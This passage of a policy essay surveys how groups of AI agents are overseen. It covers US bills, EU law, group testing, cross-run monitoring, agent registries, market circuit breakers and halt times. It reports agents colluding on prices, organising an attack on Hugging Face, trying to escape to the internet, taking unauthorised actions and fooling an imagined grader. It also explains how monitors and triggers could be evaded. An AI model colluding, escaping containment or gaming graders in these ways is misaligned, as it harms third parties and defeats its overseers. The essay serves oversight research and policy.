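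The threshold still measures only useful work inside one company. A thousand agents could organise an attack without speeding up research, and the attack would not count towards the threshold. None of the three companies is known to have set a limit on dangerous coordination, such as a maximum number of agents that may share an unsupervised channel, or on what its agents might do together with another company's.

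A developer could add a threshold for groups of models to its published framework without waiting for a new law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and California can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't. The threshold would therefore be enforceable, though the risk of fines also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

### Official guidance is ahead of the law

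Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, addresses interactions between agents more directly than the American laws. It advises organisations to test agents together as well as individually, to find risks that arise only when they interact. This is good advice for a company that runs all the agents involved, but it is harder to follow when one of them belongs to a customer or a stranger.

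Monitoring across companies is still a research topic. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists monitoring the AI ecosystem as an international scientific priority, alongside evaluating individual systems. Neither it nor the report on multi-agent systems that the Australian government commissioned from Reid and colleagues creates legal duties.

### Three bills before Congress

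Incidents involving groups of agents have helped persuade American politicians to act. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and asked for binding standards, with independent checks before internal and external deployment. The same month, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) warned of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents".

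*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that Congress had by early December, none of which was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
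| Status in early December 2026 | Revised version of a bill from July | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft, released on 2 December |
| Who evaluates? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main difference | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before a model's release | Tests before internal or external deployment |

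The FRONTIER Act began with support from both parties. It went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The act is triggered by a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in California, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the act, has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

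The SAFE AI Act reaches furthest beyond the single model. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so someone in Hugging Face's position could sue the developer. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Both powers concern how a company works, and the regulator could use the oversight requirement to demand better supervision of large groups of agents.

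The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect first, almost immediately after the bill passed. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes these orders as reserved for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Most other measures would take effect after 18 months, or in about July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

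The executive branch is already acting ahead of Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach to releases. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could examine how a developer supervises many agents together, but they would have no authority over the companies that rent its models.

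All three bills therefore still focus mainly on models and their developers, even though groups of agents were part of the reason for them. That focus might have been enough for the Hugging Face attack, because one developer ran every agent, but it would be less useful where responsibility is divided.

### Two compliant companies and 400 patients

Suppose a clinic in France orders hearing aids for 400 patients. Its purchasing agent runs on developer A's model, the supplier's agent runs on developer B's, and both developers have followed every rule.

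The clinic has authorised its agent to give approved suppliers whatever they need to deliver an order. The supplier has authorised its agent to post delivery lists for couriers on a public web page, which has been harmless because the lists have only named clinics. For an order of hearing aids, the agents agree that home delivery would be faster. The clinic's agent sends the patients' names and addresses, and the supplier's agent posts them on the page, where anyone can see who ordered a hearing aid.

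Neither model would fail its own tests, because developer A's model gave data only to an approved supplier and developer B's model published only the kind of document it was allowed to publish. As in the payroll example, the leak required the actions of both models.

| Rules | What the clinic and supplier owe | What developers A and B owe |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | A report to the authority within 72 hours, a warning to patients if the risk is high, and possibly compensation | Help with the response, if they processed the data for the two companies |
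| EU AI Act, rules for models | Nothing | Possibly an incident report each |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Probably nothing, since ordering supplies is not a listed high-risk use | Nothing |
| SB 53 or the RAISE Act, if this happened in the US | Nothing | Nothing, because the harm is far below the threshold |
| Developers' own frameworks | Nothing | Nothing, because no model crossed a capability threshold |

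The patients' best protection is the EU's 2016 data protection law, which doesn't mention agents but applies to companies that handle personal data, whatever software they use. When two companies share responsibility for the same processing, a patient can claim full compensation from either one without having to show which agent made the decisive mistake. The companies can then divide the cost between themselves.

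Under the AI Act, a breach of the patients' rights might count as a serious incident, in which case each developer would report it to the EU's AI Office. Each report would be incomplete, but the AI Office could combine the two. This depends on the developers learning of the leak and connecting it to their models. The Code makes that more likely by requiring them to follow media reports and give customers and third parties a way to report incidents.

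Different regulators could also be responsible for the two agents. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both. The AI Office would therefore supervise the supplier's agent if developer B built both the agent and its model, but a national authority would normally supervise the clinic's agent if a software firm built it on developer A's model.

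In the United States, privacy law might apply, and the patients could also sue the clinic and the supplier for negligence. They would have to show that at least one company had failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when every step looked reasonable. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might not help either, because it concerns unintended actions by models, and each of these agents did something its operator had authorised.

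Human approval is a common safeguard for agents. For example, a list of controls that LatticeFlow distributes requires it before any high-impact action. But sending an address to a supplier and posting a delivery list are both routine. A person reviewing either one without knowing about the other would probably have approved it.

Physical harm would also bring in the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. To decide whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it, including ones connected to it. This is one of the few legal tests that deal directly with interaction. The rules cover injury, property damage and lost data, but they wouldn't compensate the 400 patients for their loss of privacy alone.

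### What should the law regulate?

One argument for regulating models is that regulators would have few companies to oversee. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Regulators can get to know that few companies well. It is also easy to measure whether a model passes a computing-power threshold, a developer can test a model before it harms anyone, and one correction improves every copy.

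This last advantage makes rules for models well suited to correlated failures from shared training, but they are much less suited to the leak at the clinic, where neither model had a flaw to correct.

Thresholds also become outdated. The Code's chairs warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, far more than they had in mind. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but it would not help with a network of smaller models that together can do what a larger one can.

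Regulating companies covers more of what happens before release. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* argues for tying duties to how much a company spends on AI research and development, which would spare smaller firms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends checking both specific systems and a developer's general safety practices. Checking general practices would have been more useful at OpenAI, because staff there let the misbehaving test continue after an alert, a weakness that no test of a model would have revealed.

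But rules aimed at large developers miss most operators. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer belonged to someone who had probably never trained a model. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the federal draft behind the FRONTIER Act did not directly cover most companies that deploy AI. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft would have set federal rules for developing frontier models and largely left deployment to the states.

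Rules for systems and uses would reach those operators, who choose an agent's tools and permissions and know what it is for. Such rules are difficult because there are so many operators, doing such different things. The EU's experience suggests how slow the process can be. Its rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026 but were delayed, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. A regulator who examined the clinic's system alone would also have found nothing wrong with it.

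Competition law comes closer to regulating the interaction between agents. It prohibits companies from agreeing to fix prices, and a company can't avoid liability by having software make the agreement. Anthropic's simulated sellers agreed on minimum prices in a private channel, which would be a clear case of price fixing if real companies' agents did it. An investigator would need the messages between the agents, and either company could supply them.

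Even competition law is hard to apply when companies have made no agreement. Companies are generally allowed to respond to their rivals' prices, so two agents that learn to keep prices high without communicating may break no law. The German petrol stations' pricing programs seem to have kept margins up in this way. A law against this would have to specify how much parallel pricing is too much and which of two companies should have lowered its price first.

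## What would oversight of groups look like, and would it work?

Regulators could judge parallel prices more easily if somebody had run the pricing agents against each other before they went on sale. Most proposals for overseeing groups of agents are meant to fill gaps like this, where nobody has the relevant information or the power to act on it. Some are cheap extensions of what developers already do. Others would need new institutions and are almost entirely untested.

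### Testing agents together

A group test puts several agents in a shared setting to measure what a test of one agent can't: whether the group behaves worse than a single agent on the same job, whether its members fail at the same time, and whether one badly behaved member changes how the others behave. Researchers have studied versions of all these questions in the laboratory, but few system cards include a group test.

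OpenAI uses groups of models to test its containment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the company's November safeguards, describes teams of OpenAI's strongest models that continually try to reach the internet from its research systems. This tests whether agents could get out if someone told them to, but not whether they would try without being told, as agents unexpectedly did in July.

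Group tests are rare, probably in part because they are expensive. Running 1,000 agents as a group provides only one observation of how a group behaves. If a developer runs 30 such groups and sees no trouble, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of groups would go wrong. If it ran the same 30,000 agents separately and saw no trouble, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.01% of single agents would go wrong.

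Testing smaller groups costs less but misses more problems. If one agent in 500 would find a way to break in that the others could copy, as happened at Hugging Face, a group of ten has a 2% chance of including at least one such agent, and a group of 1,000 has an 86% chance.

Choosing which agents to test together is also hard. Ten models from different developers can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and varying their tools or instructions adds more combinations. Results also go out of date quickly. In the simulated vending market, newer models showed no collusion two months after the price agreement of July 2026. A developer can't include a competitor's unreleased model in its tests and may not know what instructions its own customers will write.

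Group tests are therefore good at finding failures but give only weak evidence that a group is safe. They are most informative when one operator runs every agent, because the test can then closely match the actual deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Before starting a job like that, a developer could test a few hundred of the same agents with the same tools and include some tasks they can't solve.

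Such a test would fit into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, partly because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. If a run trains agents to collaborate, evidence about single agents would clearly not be enough to show that the run is safe.

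### Looking across runs

OpenAI found that checking individual actions was no longer enough for agents that work for hours or days, so its monitors also review whole runs. After release, it uses both AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse and misbehaviour. 日本時事新聞 notes that they can gather evidence across several accounts, which is close to monitoring across runs.

A simple cross-run monitor counts how often something happens across all runs. Suppose an operator's agents complete a million runs a day, and one run in 100,000 visits an obscure website for innocent reasons. The operator should expect about ten visits a day and, if the runs are independent, would almost never see more than 25. Sixty visits in one day would be a clear signal that something unusual was happening, even if a monitor reading each run separately passed all 60.

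But runs of the same model are not independent, so a monitor that assumes they are will raise false alarms. It would have reported collusion when Anthropic's agents harmlessly chose the same branch name. To avoid this, an operator would first have to learn how similarly its agents normally behave. Even then, it is hard to say how many harmless trends among agents would have looked like the sudden switch to a new target on OpenAI's message board, though that switch looks easy to spot in hindsight.

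The compute needed depends on how much the operator investigates. OpenAI uses detectors that need little compute to inspect a model's internal activity at every token, and passes anything suspicious to a series of AI investigators that use progressively more. A stage that looks across runs could pick up signals too faint to justify investigating any single run. OpenAI's 20% overhead applies only to the runs it monitors, and as The Next Web pointed out in August, the company did not say what share of its total compute those runs use.

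Adding a second monitor from a different model family should catch some of what the first one misses. If each monitor misses a fraction p of the bad runs, and their misses have correlation ρ, then both miss

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two monitors each miss 10% of bad runs and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss 1%, so the second catches 90% of the runs the first misses. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%, so the second catches only 45% of those runs, which still nearly halves the number missed. The correlation between real monitors is unknown, and the figures from forecasting and programming may not apply to them.

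The difficulty is partly commercial, because a developer that wants a rival's model to monitor its agents may have to send that rival the records of an unreleased model. The developer could avoid this by running an openly released model on its own machines, but that model may be less capable than the agents it monitors.

### Knowing whose agent it is

Monitoring across companies requires a way to tell which agent did what. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose that every agent need a permanent identifier that others can't forge before it can trade in a market. A registry would link the identifier to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner, and would also link that owner to any agents that the agent helps create.

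They also want agents' actions and the main reasons for their decisions to go into an append-only ledger. Each entry contains a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone could hide the change by recomputing all the later fingerprints, unless an outsider has kept a recent one to compare.

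This ledger could have settled the dispute over the failed coffee deal if each agent had recorded how it understood "18" and "03-07-2026". But a ledger can't show that an entry was true when an agent wrote it.

The main objection is privacy. A permanent identifier would link a person's pharmacy orders, job applications and political donations if agents handled all three. A ledger that nobody can alter also conflicts with the right under EU law to have personal data erased in some circumstances.

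Two measures could reduce the problem. Agents could use temporary names that only the registry can connect to a person, much as passers-by can identify a car by its number plate without learning who owns it. Operators could keep the records themselves and put only the fingerprints in the shared ledger, so they could still delete the contents. Both measures make oversight slower. For example, if an agent changes its name every day, another company can't easily notice that the same agent has caused trouble all week.

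Rogue agents, such as the intruders at Hugging Face, also have no reason to register. Websites could refuse unregistered agents, but some agents already look like ordinary browsers, so websites would also have to make human visitors prove they are human. People who don't use agents at all would then lose privacy too.

### Markets built for agents

Identifiers are one part of the four-layer framework that Tomašev and colleagues published in December 2025 in response to the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

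| Layer | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Rules and prices that shape how agents deal with each other | A charge for slowing down a shared service |
| Baseline agent safety | Standards that each agent must meet to enter and stay in the market | A reliable way for overseers to stop the agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Detecting new kinds of failure | Watching for a cluster of agents whose joint abilities suddenly jump |
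| Regulation | Authority from outside the market | Insurance premiums that rise with the risk |

Charges are meant to fix conflicts of incentive. In the earlier example, ten agents share a service that can answer 100 requests a minute. An agent that goes from 10 requests a minute to 20 gets about 8 more answers if the others stay at 10, and about 5 more if they have already doubled. Suppose each answer is worth 1 cent to the agent, and the service charges 0.9 cents for every request above 10 a minute. Doubling then costs the agent 9 cents and brings in at most about 8, so no agent gains by doubling, whatever the others do.

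But the charge has to be about right. If an answer is worth 2 cents, doubling becomes profitable again and the original problem returns. Tomašev and colleagues concede that risks and costs are often hard to estimate in advance.

*Circuit breakers* deal with problems that develop quickly. If trading between agents suddenly surged, the market would first slow down the agents responsible and, in the worst case, pause all non-essential activity until someone worked out the cause. A bank could use something similar against 500 simultaneous withdrawals, though this would delay customers who need their money that day. Agents might also learn to stay just below a known limit, so Tomašev and colleagues want the triggers to be secret and to change over time, which would make it harder for honest operators to know what would get them stopped.

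The framework also calls for *insulation*, or separating the agents' market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls a market *permeable* if events inside it can affect the outside economy and vice versa. It cites as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that researchers attribute to automated trading. In a permeable market, a crash among agents could cause losses for people who had never used an agent.

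A completely sealed market would be safe but, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, useless. A travel agent that can compare hotels but can't book one is of little use, for example. Each connection that makes an agent more useful, such as a payment account, can also let harm spread outside the market. They therefore prefer a partly open market in which every connection is known, monitored and controlled. They suggest that people approve consequential actions, but accept that agents could produce too many to check. Agents could also have their own currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money.

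Commercial pressure works against even partial insulation. If one travel company makes its agents wait for approval and its competitor doesn't, customers who want a quick booking will go to the competitor. The cautious company loses these customers, while everyone shares the benefit of a more stable market. *Virtual Agent Economies* treats this as a collective action problem, because no single company controls how permeable the whole market is. The paper predicts that, without coordination, a large and highly permeable market will develop by accident.

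AI models are easier to insulate when there are no customers to lose. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, at what it calls "great cost and delays to frontier research". A lab can accept this because it is not yet selling the model. Something similar might work for risky industries if agents had to pass a trial in a sealed market before entering the real one.

Nobody has tested the complete framework, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of its parts still need to be developed. It also relies on its layers of defence failing for different reasons, which the evidence on shared errors makes doubtful. AI systems would do much of the monitoring and judge whether agents had fulfilled their contracts. If the traders, monitors and judges all ran on the same two or three model families, one shared flaw could make several layers fail at once.

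Group oversight also carries a risk of *capture*. Someone has to run the registry, set the charges and decide when to pause the market. A company or group of agents that gained control of those functions could switch off the safeguards or use them against competitors.

### How fast can a company stop its agents?

OpenAI's reforms after July 2026 don't require anything like a new market. In August, the company set a target of sending an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something concerning. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The central halt, Control Room, then stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

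If everything took the maximum time these limits allow, agents would have about an hour. In July, 53 agents posted nearly 400 messages an hour on the busiest message board during its first three hours. This suggests that a group can organise within an hour, but the attack that followed came days later, so an hour would have been far too short for it.

A real case in September went more slowly. 日本時事新聞 reports that a research model gained limited internet access during training on September 20. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, they overran it by about two hours. People needed the time to decide. A 35-second halt would have been less than half a percent of the total delay, so making it faster would have saved almost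 no time.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. This was a much stronger response than in June, when staff let the test continue. Monitoring had also worked quickly. The weak point was getting from an alert to a decision, which a company can practise and improve without new technology.

Control Room acts on the OpenAI machines that generate a model's output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop command into a program. For the same reason, it can't act on models running elsewhere. OpenAI built it for research workloads, such as training, evaluation and data processing. The company has other ways to cut off a customer, but none that would halt an agent running on a competitor's model. If five agents fix prices and two of them use OpenAI's models, OpenAI can stop at most those two.

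Stopping an agent can also leave work half done. The agent may have taken a payment without placing the order, or handed part of its task to agents elsewhere that will keep working. Tomašev and colleagues want stopping an agent to also stop any work it delegated, and they want a safe way to restart if the alarm was false. A single company can do this mostly by keeping good records, but separate companies need to agree on it in advance.

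OpenAI has asked governments to require developers, users, and companies that host or deploy models to secure the systems they control. Including hosts matters most for openly released models, because a host can stop a model that its developer no longer controls. But each party could stop only the systems it controls, so somebody would still have to tell them all to act at the same time.

### Who investigates afterwards

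Companies have begun to disclose more of their own failures. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree about publishing it, an internal safety group decides. OpenAI also says it will investigate failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm. This could reveal near misses that public databases lack, but the company still decides what outsiders learn.

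METR has called for independent investigation of incidents, and the Hugging Face attack shows why it can be useful. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to get the solutions to their tasks, in which case the remedy is to protect the answers better. Outside investigators found that most of the agents were trying to fool an imagined grader, an explanation OpenAI could have reached itself but didn't. If they are right, it may help more to tell agents how their work will be graded.

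Those investigators depended on OpenAI's invitation. An investigator of incidents between companies would need the power to demand evidence from every company involved, as air-accident investigators typically can from both the airline and the manufacturer. It could then compare the evidence from both sides of a failed deal. It would also need its own computing budget and, preferably, AI readers from a different model family than the agents under investigation. Because it would see trade secrets and customers' data, companies would reasonably want limits on what it could publish.

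Such a body can't stop an incident in progress, and few incidents would justify the expense. It would instead help others correct their safeguards. If investigators had explained the July attack to every developer within days, AISI might have run its own tests differently later that month.

### Norms, and agents that ignore them

People also use norms and reputation to keep each other in line without investigators. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, a November 2026 essay in the magazine Noema, Bariach and Law consider whether agents could do the same. They warn that restrained agents may lose to unrestrained ones.

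A small advantage is enough for this to happen. Suppose ruthless agents have 1% of the business in a market, restrained agents have the other 99%, and the ruthless agents' business grows 10% faster each month. Even if no restrained agent ever changed its behaviour, the ruthless ones would have half the market after about four years, because operators would move to the agents that earned more. If other agents refused to deal with cheats, and this cost the cheats more than they gained by cheating, the restrained agents would gain market share instead.

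Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently. Whether this deters cheating depends on how often cheats are caught. Suppose cheating earns $1,000, 10% of cheats are caught, and those caught must also return the $1,000. The deposit must then exceed $9,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If half of all cheats are caught, it only has to be more than $1,000. Poor detection therefore requires large deposits, which big companies can afford more easily than small companies.

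Reputation has a similar weakness. An agent with a bad reputation can return under a new name unless names are scarce or expensive, which they were not on Moltbook. Norms can also help agents do harm, as on OpenAI's message board, where the customs that agents developed made them better at misbehaving together.

There is good evidence that better-aligned models remove most of the problem inside a single organisation. The ethics gap was much smaller in Claude Opus 4.5's consultancies, and Mythos 5 agents made truces with each other. Neither improvement came from a registry or deposit. But a model that makes peace with its copies doesn't necessarily respect outsiders, since Mythos 5 also took most of the unauthorised actions at AISI.

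*When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a forum post, suggests that OpenAI's message board may have spread a group identity among the agents. It cites research in which language models could identify with one running copy, a persona or a whole model family, and in which conversation easily changed which one. If the post is right, a model that behaves well alone might behave differently after hours of messages from its copies. This is speculation, and the investigators' sample is some evidence against it, since most of the agents in it did not mention helping their peers or the group.

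The market problem would remain even if alignment worked perfectly for everyone who wanted it, because a company can choose well-behaved models for its own agents but not for its competitors'. Better alignment is probably more useful than norms among agents within one company, but norms backed by penalties matter more between companies. Without those penalties, operators would also stop using restrained agents.

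### Cooperation without collusion

Training agents to cooperate may reduce miscoordination and conflict, but it may also help them collude. Agents need the same abilities to share a fishing lake as to run a cartel. In both cases, each agent must hold back, trust the others to hold back and respond if one of them cheats. This restraint leaves more fish for everyone who uses the lake, but it raises prices for the cartel's customers.

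A developer therefore can't judge the training by how well agents cooperate. The developer would need pairs of tests with the same structure, one in which cooperation helps outsiders and one in which it harms them. If training raised cooperation over the lake from 50% to 90% and price fixing from 20% to 60%, the model would have become more cooperative without learning when to cooperate. This is a real danger, since OpenAI's training in collaboration also reinforced unapproved collaboration.

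Cutting off communication between competitors would help against open agreements, but Anthropic's sellers kept matching prices without a private channel. Such a ban would also prevent useful contact, such as one seller warning another about a fraudulent buyer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transaction records for suspicious patterns, including supposedly independent sellers whose prices move together. An overseer would also need to know the sellers' costs to tell collusion from competition.

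Even people who design agent markets can find the distinction hard to make. *Virtual Agent Economies* gives the example of two personal assistants that try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way, and the other compensates it. This looks like good cooperation, since both users end up better off.

Suppose the first user would pay up to $200 for the room, the second would pay up to $300, and the hotel will accept as little as $100. If the assistants bid against each other, the first drops out at $200 and the second pays about that much. If the second assistant instead pays the first $50 to withdraw, it gets the room for $100 and spends $150 in total. Each user is $50 better off, and the hotel gets $100 less. Competition authorities call this bid rigging when companies do it. Few people would mind if two holidaymakers settled a clash this way, but if every guest's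 assistant did it, the hotel would rarely get more than its minimum price.
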